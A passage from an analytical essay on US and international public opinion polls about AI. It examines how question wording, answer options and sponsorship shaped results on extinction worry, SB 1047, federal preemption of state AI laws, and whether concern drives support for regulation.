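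Besides using a different scale, AIPI asked about a threat rather than the end of humanity, and it surveyed only voters. But Monmouth also asked about a "threat to the existence of the human race" in January 2023, and 55% were worried. Monmouth offered two answers for people who were worried and two for people who were not, while AIPI offered three for the concerned and one for the unconcerned. Someone only slightly concerned could choose "not too worried" in Monmouth's poll but would probably have chosen "somewhat concerned" in AIPI's. Nobody has tested the two scales on random halves of the same sample, so it is unclear how much of the 21-point gap they explain.

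A "not sure" option mostly affects how divided people seem to be. In January 2023, a Monmouth telephone poll found that 55% favoured a federal agency to regulate AI, similar to the one that approves drugs, while 41% opposed it and 4% took neither side. In July, an online AIPI poll found 56% in favour of an agency, 14% against and 30% on neither side. Many people with no real view were presumably counted as opponents in the first poll and as undecided in the second. However, AIPI also left out the comparison with drugs, which may have affected opposition.

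Middle options have a similar effect, and their exact wording matters. In June 2026, Pew Research Center and AIPI both asked Americans whether they were more excited or more concerned about AI.

| June 2026 | More concerned | More excited | Middle option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, all adults | 52% | 9% | 37% ("equally concerned and excited") |
| AIPI, likely voters | 56% | 18% | 19% ("totally neutral") |

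Pew's middle option attracted almost twice as many people as AIPI's. Pew's "equally concerned and excited" suits people with strong but mixed feelings, while AIPI's "totally neutral" suits people who don't feel much either way. The concerned shares were similar in both polls, so it seems that the people who might have chosen a middle option like Pew's mainly chose the excited side in AIPI's poll. Concerned Americans outnumbered excited ones by nearly six to one in Pew's poll and by three to one in AIPI's.

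Listing AI as a possible answer also makes people more likely to choose it. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 people in Britain to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. From their answers, it estimated that 9% of British adults would mention AI. When YouGov gave Britons a list in 2023, 17% chose robots or AI. Climate change was a more common answer when people wrote their own (58%) than when they chose from the list (38%). Rethink Priorities suggested that people may not think of AI until they see it listed, or may be embarrassed to mention it unprompted.

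Estimates of probability are even more sensitive to the answer options. In March 2023, the research firm Public First gave Americans six options for the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction within a hundred years. The median answer was 1%, the third-lowest option. Three months later, Rethink Priorities asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction before 2100. The median was 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%. The two options below 1% may have made very small probabilities seem reasonable to Public First's respondents. The difference is a reason to treat either median as a rough sign of how people feel about the danger rather than as a forecast.

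Time limits seem to matter more when respondents can compare them. In 2018, GovAI asked people whether automation and AI would create more jobs than they eliminated, randomly giving each person a time limit of 10, 20 or 50 years, or none. The answers did not differ by more than chance would explain. But when Rethink Priorities asked each respondent about extinction within both 10 and 50 years, 9% thought it at least moderately likely within 10 years and 22% within 50. The difference in subject could explain the contrast, but people who see only one time limit may also pay little attention to it.

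### What people think "AI" means

Changing the name of the technology has had little effect in experiments. In 2018, GovAI asked 2,000 Americans whether "AI", "AI and robots" or "robots" required careful management, with about a third of them seeing each term. About 82% to 84% of each group agreed. If the term made no difference, differences at least this large would arise by chance about 15% of the time.

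The experiment was a fairly weak test, however. Agreement that a technology needs careful management is so high that changing the technology's name could hardly raise it much. All the respondents had also just read GovAI's description of AI and five examples of its uses, so they may have pictured similar technologies whichever term the question used. A question that divided people more evenly, asked without the description, would be more likely to reveal an effect.

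The term used in a question changes which technologies people think of. In the same survey, 36% of those asked about AI said Google Search used it, compared with 52% of those asked about automation and 22% of those asked about robotics. Many people also failed to recognise AI in services they probably used. Only 28% thought film or book recommendations involved it, while 64% thought sociable robots did. These answers date from four years before ChatGPT, and people may now think of chatbots first.

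Describing AI as if it were human doesn't seem to matter much either. In most of their experiment, Hou and colleagues gave people articles that differed only in whether they used this kind of language. One version mentioned how AI models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The wording made no substantial difference to whether people feared losing control of AI or thought it was good for society, although repeated exposure over months or years could still have an effect.

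Pew's results changed little when it changed its definition of AI. In 2021, its question on excitement and concern described AI as computer programs that learn tasks humans typically do, such as recognising speech (Pew Research Center, 2025). Pew later dropped that description. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37% in November 2021 with the description and 38% in December 2022 without it. A shift in opinion during 2022 could have hidden an effect of the new wording, but the later rise to 52% by August 2023 clearly had another cause, because the wording stayed the same.

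Monmouth's definition might have had a larger effect. Its January 2023 poll described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and 9% of respondents expected more good than harm from it, while 41% expected more harm. In a Rethink Priorities poll that April, 48% expected more good and 31% expected more harm. Elsey and Moss, who ran the April poll, suggested that Monmouth's description could have made people imagine hostile machines.

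The answer options also differed. In Monmouth's poll, 46% of respondents chose "equal" amounts of good and harm. Rethink Priorities' poll offered more degrees of good and harm, and 19% were neutral. Someone who thought AI would do slightly more good than harm might have chosen "equal" in the first poll and a mildly positive answer in the second. That could explain much of the 39-point gap in optimism, but it doesn't explain well why a higher share expected harm in Monmouth's poll. The definition could explain that, and so could the differences between a random telephone sample and online volunteers.

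Two polls of Americans in 2025 also seemed to conflict. In a poll by the firm Ipsos, 42% thought that the benefits of AI products and services outweighed the drawbacks, while 41% did not. In Pew's poll, 50% were more concerned than excited about AI, and 10% were more excited than concerned. These results are compatible, because someone might find AI products useful but worry about their growing role in daily life. Pew also offered an answer for people with mixed feelings, which 38% chose.

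For *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, the newsletter Second Raven put Ipsos's question to 500 American adults in October 2025 and had an AI interviewer ask what they had been thinking about when they answered. Most had thought of tools such as ChatGPT, and 36% had considered at least some effects on society. Of those who had thought only about effects on individuals, 62% saw more benefits than drawbacks and 10% disagreed, compared with 31% and 39% of those who had thought about society.

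Second Raven concluded that what people were thinking about had determined their answers. That conclusion goes too far, because the newsletter did not randomly assign people to think about either themselves or society. People who already disliked AI may have been more likely to mention lost jobs or surveillance when the interviewer asked them to explain. Second Raven also repeated Ipsos's question and found 50% agreement and 20% disagreement overall, far from the even split in Ipsos's poll. Since the same question gave quite different results, different pictures of AI can't fully explain the disagreement between Ipsos and Pew.

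### A few points or tens of points

The table below compares the size of these effects with the quality of the evidence for them.

| What changed | Evidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments before the pause question | Random assignment | Up to 4 points, within chance |
| "AI", "robots" or both | Random assignment | Up to 3 points, within chance |
| Questions before the extinction question | Two polls, same pollster | None in the share concerned |
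| AI on a list instead of in people's own words | Two polls, different pollsters | 8 points |
| The alternative to a temporary ban | Two questions in one poll | 42 points |
| Scale of concern, and "threat" instead of "end" | Two polls, different sponsors | 30 points |
| Definition of AI, answer options and sample | Two polls, different pollsters | 39 points in the share expecting more good |
| Agreeing that AI is the greatest threat instead of choosing it from five | Two polls, six years apart | 46 points |

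Renaming the technology or adding a sentence or two of argument appears to move answers by a few points at most. Differences of tens of points come from changing the choices, either by offering a different alternative or by asking people to compare AI with other threats. Changing the response scale or the definition of AI may have effects that large, but the available polls that differ in these ways also differ in others, so the effects can't be separated.

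The better experiments found small effects, but they tested fairly mild changes. YouGov's three versions all described a six-month pause on "some kinds" of AI development, and none mentioned a downside for respondents themselves. A more useful experiment would randomly vary what seems to matter most, such as whether respondents get AIPI's scale or Monmouth's, or whether AI is defined as a thinking computer or as a tool. Until a pollster runs one, a gap of 20 or 30 points between two polls is weak evidence that public opinion has changed, unless both gave people the same choices.

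## Polls on particular bills, and who pays for them

In August 2024, 28% of likely voters in a California poll supported Senate Bill 1047, a state bill on the safety of large AI models. A month later, 62% of likely voters in another poll supported it. An opponent of the bill promoted the first poll, while a supporter and a critic worded the second together.

State senator Scott Wiener's bill would have applied to developers that spent more than $100 million on training a model. That was above the estimated cost of any known model at the time, according to The American Prospect, a liberal magazine. These developers would have had to write plans for preventing mass casualties and damage. If a model caused harm or imminently threatened public safety, the state's attorney general could have sued a developer that had ignored its plan or whose plan fell short of industry best practice.

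### What pollsters told voters about SB 1047

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) polled Californians in July, and the Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) contains the full results. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) reports the August poll, which Rosenblatt's firm, Bold Decision, carried out and the California Chamber of Commerce promoted. For the September poll, AIPI agreed the wording with Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who was sceptical of regulating AI. The results are in AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

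| | AIPI, 9 July | Bold Decision, 9–12 August | AIPI and Ball, 13–14 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the bill would do | Require safety tests; make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken appropriate precautions | Create a state agency to determine how AI models can be developed | Require safety protocols, audits and certification; create a state board; let the attorney general sue |
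| Whom it would burden | Companies that develop advanced AI | "Small startup companies", which might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines | Developers of large AI models |
| Argument for | AI could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons | None | AI could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons |
| Argument against | Red tape, less innovation, companies leaving, harm to small and open-source developers | Companies leaving and taking investment and jobs with them | Power concentrated in fewer AI companies, harm to open-source AI |
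| Sample | 1,000 Californians | 1,005 likely voters | 1,018 likely voters |
| Support | 59% | 28% | 62% |
| Oppose | 20% | 46% | 25% |
| Neither | 22% | 26% | 13% |

Bold Decision told respondents about a new agency, but not about safety tests or the disasters that Wiener wanted the bill to prevent. The agency was also the least popular of the eight parts of the bill that AIPI asked about separately in July. 53% supported a new state division to oversee developers, compared with 74% for safety measures. Still, only 13% opposed the division, so mentioning an agency can't by itself explain why 46% opposed the bill in August.

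The description of who would pay was misleading, because a company that can spend more than $100 million on training one model is hardly a small startup. The Chamber told The American Prospect that the question came directly from the bill's text on financial penalties. That may justify the size of the fines in the question, but not its description of who would pay them. Bold Decision also wrote that companies would face fines for not carrying out "orders from state bureaucrats", a phrase that few supporters of any law would use.

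Just before this question, respondents read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years. They then rated how important it was for the state to lead the industry, and 80% called it very or somewhat important. Bold Decision next told them that companies might leave because of SB 1047 and asked for their view "given everything you just read".

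AIPI's July question was fairer, but its wording also helped the bill. Few people would object to holding developers liable for a catastrophe only if they had failed to take appropriate precautions. AIPI didn't mention a new agency, and it had the bill's opponents accuse supporters of "fear mongering", which may have made the opponents sound dismissive of real dangers.

Ball and AIPI removed that accusation and added the audits, the state board and the lawsuits. Support was 3 points higher than in July and opposition was 5 points higher, but chance could explain either change. A fuller description, in wording a critic had approved, evidently didn't reduce support for the bill much.

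The joint poll may not have tested the most effective case against the bill. Its main question left out jobs and the threat that companies would leave, which probably matter more to most voters than open-source software. In a later question, respondents read the names of prominent supporters and critics, along with a warning that the bill could burden startups and slow innovation. They sided with the supporters by 48% to 33%, so the lead shrank from 37 points to 15. Some may have been reacting to the names, which included Elon Musk among the supporters and Nancy Pelosi among the critics.

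### How much of the gap was wording

Support probably did not collapse in August and recover by September. The American Prospect reported that AIPI found 65% support in early August and 70% later that month, before and after Bold Decision's poll. Legislators amended the bill that summer to meet some of the industry's objections, which might have raised support a little in September.

Differences between the samples don't explain much either. All three polls were online, and the August and September polls both covered likely voters. AIPI's July poll was less precise than its sample size suggests. Its margin of error was 5.2 points, the same as for an equally weighted random sample of about 355 people.

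Bold Decision offered "neutral" as an answer, while AIPI's July poll offered "not sure". Among people who took a side, support was 75% in July, 38% in August and 71% in September. The gap between August and September is 33 points, almost the same as the 34-point gap in the published figures.

Differences between the questionnaires therefore probably explain most of the gap. No pollster changed one phrase at a time, so we can't tell which phrase had the largest effect. Bold Decision's result is best read as a test of a campaign message. If voters had heard only from opponents, the bill might well have lost its majority, though fewer than half of Bold Decision's respondents opposed it.

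Support in AIPI's polls was also weaker than it appears from the headline figures. In July, 59% supported the bill, but only 47% said their state legislators should vote for it, and 38% were not sure. Some respondents evidently liked the description of the bill but were not ready to recommend a vote for it.

The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, one of the bill's co-sponsors, had found 77% support in May, a higher share than in any of AIPI's polls. The legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, about two weeks after the joint poll.

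### Whether Congress should block state laws

SB 1047 also raised the question of whether states should regulate AI developers at all. Bold Decision found that 51% of likely voters in California thought the federal government was best placed to make AI policy, while 25% chose the state. In the joint poll, 47% wanted California to take the lead if Congress did not act, and 34% wanted only federal regulation. A person could prefer a federal law and still want California to act until one passed.

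In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have banned state AI laws for ten years. The Senate rejected the ban by 99 votes to 1 that summer, but supporters of preemption tried again in November, through the annual military spending bill. According to the National Governors Association's *The White House National Legislative Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, President Trump told officials in a December executive order to prepare a national policy that would override conflicting state laws, and the White House published its recommendations to Congress in March 2026.

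Groups on both sides commissioned polls during this fight. The table compares some of their results with those of pollsters that had no declared position.

| Poll | Sponsor's position on preemption | Choice offered | For state laws | For blocking them, or for federal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Family Studies, November 2025 | Against | Oppose or support blocking states through a military spending bill | 57% | 19% |
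| Demand Progress, November 2025 | Against | States should or should not be allowed to make AI laws | 52% | 35% |
| Tech Oversight Project, December 2025 | Against | States should be able to pass AI laws or be prohibited from doing so | 57% | 24% |
| TechNet, November 2025 | For one national standard | Fifty state policies or one national policy | 29% | 71% |
| Annenberg, February–March 2026 | None | Whether state governments or the federal government should take the lead | 15% | 52% |
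| YouGov, April 2026 | None | Oppose or support preemption | 40% | 31% |

*Poll* comes from the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group that opposes preemption, and YouGov did the interviews. *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3 to 1 Margin* (Toscano and Bailey, 2025) reported a similar result from the group's earlier poll in June, in which 763 voters were asked plainly about blocking state regulation for ten years.

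The November question mentioned the military spending bill, so some people may have objected to adding an unrelated measure to that bill even if they didn't object to preemption itself. YouGov's *Would you support or oppose the federal government blocking states* (2025) asked 14,928 adults that month about blocking state AI laws, without mentioning the military, and neither side had a majority. That survey covered all adults rather than just voters, which may also explain part of the difference.

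Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children's use of media, polled 1,022 voters in May 2025. *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reports that 59% opposed putting the ten-year ban in the budget bill. Republicans opposed it too, by 50% to 31%. The poll's more striking figures are less reliable. For example, 81% agreed with a statement that AI was exciting but risky and that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". The statement gave only one side's case, and people had to reject all of it to disagree.

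TechNet, an association of technology executives, has run the main industry polls on the subject. In TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), 1,978 registered voters chose between "a single national development policy" for AI and "50 individual states mandating their own". They could not answer that they were unsure or that they wanted both national and state rules. Two questions earlier, they had considered a statement that a single standard would give companies clear rules and keep the country competitive.

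In that first choice, 71% of respondents preferred one national policy. They then answered a dozen more questions, most of them built around arguments for a national standard. When TechNet repeated the choice, 75% preferred one policy. TechNet's *National AI Attitudes Survey* (June 2025) had used the same design, and support rose from 71% to 76%. The arguments seem to have persuaded few people, so most of the majority came from the choice itself or from what respondents had already read.

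A month after TechNet's November poll, the same firm, Morning Consult, interviewed registered voters for the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies. Tech Oversight Project's *National Tracking Poll* (2025) shows 57% in favour of letting states pass AI laws and 24% in favour of stopping states from doing so. The question cited local needs as a reason to let states pass laws, and sparing companies a "patchwork of regulations" as a reason to stop them. But it introduced the issue as an executive order by President Trump, and respondents had just answered a question about whether his dinner with technology leaders gave those leaders undue influence.

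These results conflict less than they appear to. Someone who wants a national law that states can add to would choose TechNet's single policy rather than fifty separate ones, and would also tell the Tech Oversight Project that states should be able to legislate. When Demand Progress offered that position directly, 53% of likely voters chose a minimum federal standard that states could add to, while 34% wanted a single standard with no additions. In Common Sense Media's poll, 73% wanted both levels of government to regulate AI. Even in TechNet's November poll, 70% agreed that national standards could still let states address their own residents' concerns.

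Republicans' views are less clear. In the Demand Progress poll, they favoured allowing state AI laws by 47% to 41%, but preferred a single national standard to a federal minimum by 46% to 38%. Many of them may object to leaving AI unregulated more than they value the states' power to regulate it. The question about a national standard followed several about the two parties' dispute over the military spending bill, and about a third of the original sample did not answer it.

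People can also trust states more and still want the federal government to lead. Mahoning Matters, an Ohio news site, reported from the Common Sense Media poll that 53% of voters trusted state and local leaders more to regulate AI appropriately, while 15% trusted federal lawmakers more. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked its probability panel in early 2026 who should take the lead, 52% chose the federal government and 15% chose the states, with 33% not sure. In the Fox News poll that Balara reported in December 2025, voters could also choose the industry itself, and 28% did, while 26% chose state governments and 24% chose Congress.

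Most Americans probably want federal rules without a ban on state ones. But in several of these polls, about a quarter to a third of respondents were unsure, and none of the questions described a complete federal law that people could compare with the state laws it would replace.

### Asking people after they have heard both sides

The Program for Public Consultation, at the University of Maryland, briefs people before polling them, to avoid uninformed answers. In July and August 2025, it explained proposals to 1,202 adults, gave them arguments for and against, and then asked for a decision. Experts from each side had reviewed the text. The results are in its report *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

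One proposal would require AI programs to pass a test before being used for important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job. Respondents rated five arguments for it and five against, alternating between the two sides. Between 77% and 84% found each supporting argument convincing, and between 59% and 69% found each opposing one convincing. In the end, 79% favoured the proposal and 20% opposed it, close to the 81% in favour in 2024.

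The questionnaire in the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) included opponents' arguments that testing would slow innovation, raise prices for consumers and give federal officials too much power over AI. The most convincing was the last, which 69% of respondents found convincing. Support for testing was therefore not just a result of people being unaware of its drawbacks.

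The method is less useful for measuring how the briefing changed opinions. The researchers didn't ask respondents about the proposal before briefing them or ask an unbriefed group the same question, so support might have been higher, lower or the same without the briefing. Their respondents also came from opt-in panels, and people willing to read policy arguments for 20 minutes may be unusually interested in politics.

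Balance is hard to achieve even with reviewers from both sides. Two of the supporting arguments described people harmed by AI's mistakes or misuse, including workers wrongly accused of fraud, some of whom lost their homes. The opposing arguments were mostly about markets, innovation and government in general. Stories of harm tend to be more vivid than warnings about lost innovation, which has no identifiable victims.

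Respondents may also have tended to agree with whatever they read. At least 53% must have found both the most convincing objection and the argument that companies cut corners on safety convincing, though that could instead reflect careful thought about a hard choice. Some supporters were unenthusiastic. On a scale from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable", 70% rated the proposal above 5, so at least 9% of respondents favoured it while considering it tolerable at best.

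The survey partly rebuts the charge that support for regulation is uninformed, because a large majority still favoured a specific rule after hearing strong objections and taking them seriously. It doesn't show that the public understands AI well or that support would survive a long campaign with unequal spending. It is also weak evidence of opinion on bills like SB 1047, because a test for software that screens loan applications is a different policy from safety rules for developers of the largest models.

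### What to check in a sponsored poll

Morning Consult's two polls show that the questionnaire matters more than the name of the polling firm. It helps to read the questionnaire from the first question, because earlier questions may have influenced how people answered the one in the headline. If the sponsor has not published it, there is little reason to rely on the result yet. Politico's California newsletter published the Chamber's figures on SB 1047 before the Chamber released the full results, so the newsletter's first readers could not have checked how Bold Decision had described the bill.

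The next step is to compare the question with the bill. Tech Oversight Project's *Obernolte and Trahan’s Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) covers the districts of two representatives who had proposed a preemption bill. It reports that 56% of likely voters in one district and 63% in the other opposed efforts to weaken laws on catastrophic risk. The sponsors of a bill that sets a national standard would not describe it as weakening the law, and many voters who oppose weakening the law might support the standard. The release also omits the share of voters in favour, so 56% could be a narrow lead or a large one.

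Press releases can differ from the results they summarise. TechNet's *New Poll* (2025) led with the 75% who preferred a national policy after hearing TechNet's arguments, not the 71% who preferred one before. It also reported that 68% thought state and local authorities should not set "security standards" for AI, but the question was about "national security standards", which people would much more readily say local authorities should not set. Moore (2025), TechNet's chief executive, cited the 76% from June in an article on whether Congress should pause state AI laws, which the poll had not covered.

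Opponents of preemption have done the same. The Institute for Family Studies claimed that "majorities across parties" rejected it, but 43% of Trump voters were opposed, 25% were in favour and 32% were unsure. Demand Progress' *As Democratic Leader Jeffries Keeps Quiet* reported that 79% of independent voters wanted Democratic leaders to oppose a preemption bill, but according to its own topline, only people who had identified themselves as Democrats were asked. The 79% can't describe independents in general, and probably comes from a small group who gave a different party label elsewhere in the survey.

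The Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) reported that majorities of both parties agreed on 106 policies nationally, including AI rules. The researchers had picked the questions because earlier surveys had found agreement on them, so the results can show that agreement also exists in competitive states and districts, but not how often Democrats and Republicans agree on policy in general.

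Readers can't check polls that a sponsor paid for but never released, so a campaign that commissions five polls and publishes only the most favorable one can mislead even if it reports every number accurately. The best protection is to look for a poll from the other side, or one whose questions both sides helped write. Results that are awkward for the sponsor also deserve extra weight, because the sponsor had no reason to design the questions to produce them. One example is the Republican preference for a single national standard in Demand Progress's poll.

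## Whether concern explains support for regulation

In early 2026, 42% of American adults expected AI to have a negative impact on the country over the next ten years, and 65% said the government had done too little to regulate it. These figures come from a survey of 1,330 citizens, reported in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026). At least 23% of respondents therefore wanted more regulation without expecting AI to harm the country overall.

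The claim that fear explains support for regulation could mean three things. The first is that worried people support regulation more than others do, which a single survey can test by comparing the two groups. The second is that worry causes the support. Testing this takes an experiment in which researchers make a random group of people more worried and then ask everyone about policy. The third is that most supporters of regulation are worried people, which depends on how many worried people there are as well as on how they answer.

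Any of these can be true while another is false. If 5% of the public were terrified of AI and all of them wanted it regulated, they would support regulation more than other people, but they would make up only a small part of a 65% majority.

### Whether worried people want more regulation

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a December 2025 survey of 14,239 adults from online panels in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated, on seven-point scales, whether AI was more of an opportunity or a risk to human society and whether they agreed that AI requires regulation. The average for regulation was 5.3, where 4 is neutral.

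People who leaned towards calling AI a risk scored 0.63 points higher on support for regulation than people who leaned towards calling it an opportunity. This comparison controls for country, age, education, income, trust and several other traits. The gap is modest, at about 0.4 of a standard deviation, and similar to the gaps between people with high and low education (0.66) and between people over 65 and under 35 (0.60).

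Support did not rise steadily with perceived risk, however. People who called AI neither an opportunity nor a risk supported regulation least, scoring 0.21 points below those who saw an opportunity. Some of them probably chose the middle of both scales because they had no opinion or were rushing. About 39% of respondents failed a check of whether they were reading the questions to the end.

Without adjustment for other traits, the correlation between perceived risk and support for regulation was only 0.11, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 a perfect one. Perceived risk alone therefore accounts for about 1% of the variation in support (0.11 squared). The dip in the middle of the scale lowers this figure. Combining the seven countries also lowers it, because Chinese respondents were the most optimistic about AI and also had the highest average support for regulating it.

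*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found a much stronger link in a survey of 1,099 American adults, which the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, ran between May and July 2023. The study measured perceived risk by averaging people's agreement with four statements: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that it may harm the respondent, people in the United States and future generations. It compared this average with support for slowing AI development and for banning some advanced kinds of AI.

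A rise of one standard deviation in perceived risk was associated with an increase of 0.49 standard deviations in support for a slowdown and 0.59 in support for bans, with trust and demographic traits held constant. Those increases equal about 0.8 and 1.0 points on the survey's seven-point scales. A model based on demographics and trust explained 28% of the variation in support for a slowdown and 20% for bans. When Bullock and colleagues added perceived risk to the model, both figures rose to 46%.

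Part of the contrast with the seven-country survey probably comes from differences in the policies asked about. Someone who thinks AI is a great opportunity can easily agree that it "requires regulation" but is unlikely to want it banned. An average of four answers is also more reliable than a single answer, and less reliable measures make correlations look weaker.

Some respondents' tendency to agree with any statement may have inflated the American result, though. Agreeing with any of the four statements about risk or the three about bans raised a respondent's score, so someone who agreed with everything would have scored high on both. One of the three statements about a slowdown was worded the opposite way, which partly cancels this effect, and the link with perceived risk was indeed weaker for slowdowns than for bans.

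In the Rethink Priorities poll of April 2023, Elsey and Moss found that support for a pause in AI research was higher among people who worried more, expected more harm or thought extinction within 50 years more likely. In the same poll, 70% favoured and 21% opposed a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. People who expected more good than harm from AI were more likely to oppose the agency, but the estimates were too uncertain to show whether people's support for it was related to how much they worried or how likely they thought extinction was.

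### Wanting rules and wanting stricter rules

German data show a similar difference between wanting some regulation and wanting more of it. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) used a June 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 people aged 14 and over. About 90% thought there should be legal requirements for AI.

Cremaschi and colleagues built a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of how survey answers depend on one another. Software searches for the arrows between questions that best fit the data without needless complexity. For each question, it then estimates how likely each answer is, given the answers to the questions with arrows pointing to it. An arrow means that one answer helps predict another, but may not cause it.

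In this network, the fear that AI will become uncontrollable predicts what people think of the European Union's AI rules, then still a proposal, and that opinion predicts whether they want legal requirements. No arrow runs directly from the fear to wanting legal requirements. Among people who strongly agreed that they feared uncontrollable AI, 48% thought the EU's rules were not strict enough, compared with 17% of those who strongly disagreed.

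Yet the two groups hardly differed on whether there should be legal requirements at all. Combining the network's published probabilities gives about 91% support among the most fearful and 88% among the least fearful. Because support was nearly universal, there was little difference for fear to explain.

Cremaschi and colleagues attribute 87.7% of the variance in opinions of the EU rules to fear of uncontrollable AI, compared with 0.4% of the variance in support for legal requirements. The 87.7% probably describes variation in the model's predictions, not in people's answers. The published probabilities imply that fear accounts for only about 9% of the variation between individuals in whether they said the rules were not strict enough.

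People who worry about AI support regulation more than others do. The difference is small on whether AI needs rules, and much larger on whether to make rules stricter, slow development or ban something.

### Choosing between safety and innovation

Lundgren and Tallberg also ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between proposals whose features vary at random. Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare. A proposal had three features:

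- its aim was either to strengthen people's safety or to strengthen technological innovation;
- either government authorities or technology firms would develop it;
- it would apply either nationally or internationally.

One pair might include a national safety rule written by a government and an international one written by technology firms. Respondents picked the proposal they preferred and rated both. Because the features varied independently, the researchers could average over thousands of pairs to see how much each feature mattered.

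People chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and proposals aimed at innovation about 44% of the time, a gap of about 12 percentage points. The gap was about 17 points among Americans. Preferences for government over firms and for international over national rules were much weaker, at about 3 points each.

The 12-point gap understates how often safety won when people had to choose between the two aims. In about 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same aim, so the choice couldn't show which aim people preferred. In the other 57%, the gap was about 22 points (12.5/0.57). People clearly preferred safety in those pairs, choosing it over innovation roughly 61% of the time.

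The experiment randomly varied which proposals mentioned safety, so it shows that a safety aim makes people more likely to choose a proposal. Lundgren and Tallberg also found that this preference was stronger among people who saw AI as a risk, thought its consequences unpredictable or expected it to affect them badly. This link between concern and choice is a correlation, because concern was not randomly assigned and worried people may differ from others in ways that the survey didn't measure.

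The experiment also measured which kind of regulation people prefer rather than whether they want any. Someone can prefer a safety rule to an innovation rule and still think neither is needed.

### Whether raising concern raises support

Concern about AI could be linked to support for regulation without causing it. In the German survey, 60% of people who thought the EU's rules were not strict enough strongly feared uncontrollable AI, compared with 29% of those who thought the rules appropriate. Fear may have led people to want stricter rules, but some people may be afraid because they believe nobody is regulating AI properly.

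An experiment that changes how worried people are can settle whether worry leads to support for regulation or the reverse. Few experiments have done this and then measured support for policies. In a 2024 experiment, summarised by Bullock and colleagues, Heinrich and Witko presented AI as something that replaces workers. This raised support for regulation among people who knew more about technology. The result is some evidence that a specific worry can change what people want from the government, but it is weaker evidence than an effect across the whole sample would be, and the worry was about jobs rather than a danger to humanity.

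YouGov's 2023 experiment on the proposed six-month pause came closer to testing fear of catastrophe. Support was only slightly higher among people who read a warning of "profound risks" than among those who read no argument, and chance could easily produce the gap. YouGov asked people how concerned they were before showing them the warning, not after, so its data can't show whether the warning frightened them. If it didn't, the experiment provides little evidence of how fear affects support for a pause.

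Reassurance may lower support for regulation. In the experiment by Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, positive messages about AI and the environment lowered support, as one would expect if concern affects support. However, the messages may have changed people's views on regulation in another way, such as by making companies seem more responsible.

The same difficulty affects nearly any message meant to frighten people. An article warning that companies can't control their systems is alarming, but also an argument for regulating those companies. A reader could accept the argument without feeling any more afraid. To separate the effect of fear from the effect of the argument, researchers would need messages that are equally frightening but differ in whether a law could prevent the harm.

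### An evening at Harvard

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) measured changes in concern about human extinction at a public talk at Harvard University in March 2026. The talk was about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, who co-wrote the book and heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments, and the audience also asked questions.

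Of about 180 people present, 89 answered the same survey before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that companies went on developing it largely unimpeded. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 kept it the same. The increase was largest among those new to the subject. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about these arguments, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

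The audience had chosen to attend a talk about the end of humanity, and 57% of them already put the danger at 40% or more before it began. There was no comparison group that heard a different talk. Although the survey was anonymous, some people may have given higher answers afterwards because they sensed that the speaker wanted them to.

The study still indicates how far a direct argument can move people. Its sympathetic audience moved 6 points on average. It can't show whether this shift changed their views on regulation, because the survey didn't ask about any regulation. The nearest question was whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Agreement rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement from 73% to 85%, but someone who agrees could still oppose every law proposed to reduce that risk.

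### The same people four months apart

Researchers can also look for cause and effect by interviewing the same people more than once. Annenberg surveyed 1,241 of its February and March 2026 respondents again in June and July. According to its topline, the share who said the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65% to 68%, while the share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country fell from 42% to 39%. Chance could explain either change, so opinion was probably stable on both questions.

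Views on data centres changed much more, with opposition to building new ones in the respondent's area rising from 49% to 61%. Americans as a whole had not become more pessimistic about AI in those four months, so growing pessimism can't explain the rise. People may have learned more about electricity bills or about plans near their homes. Support for restricting AI can evidently grow for reasons that a question about AI's overall impact does not capture.

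These interviews could also show whether the people who became more pessimistic were those who began to want more regulation. That comparison would rule out stable differences between people, such as education or temperament, as the explanation. Annenberg has published only the overall changes. Data on individual changes would still not show which opinion changed first, since both could have shifted between the two interviews.

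### If the worried answered like the unworried

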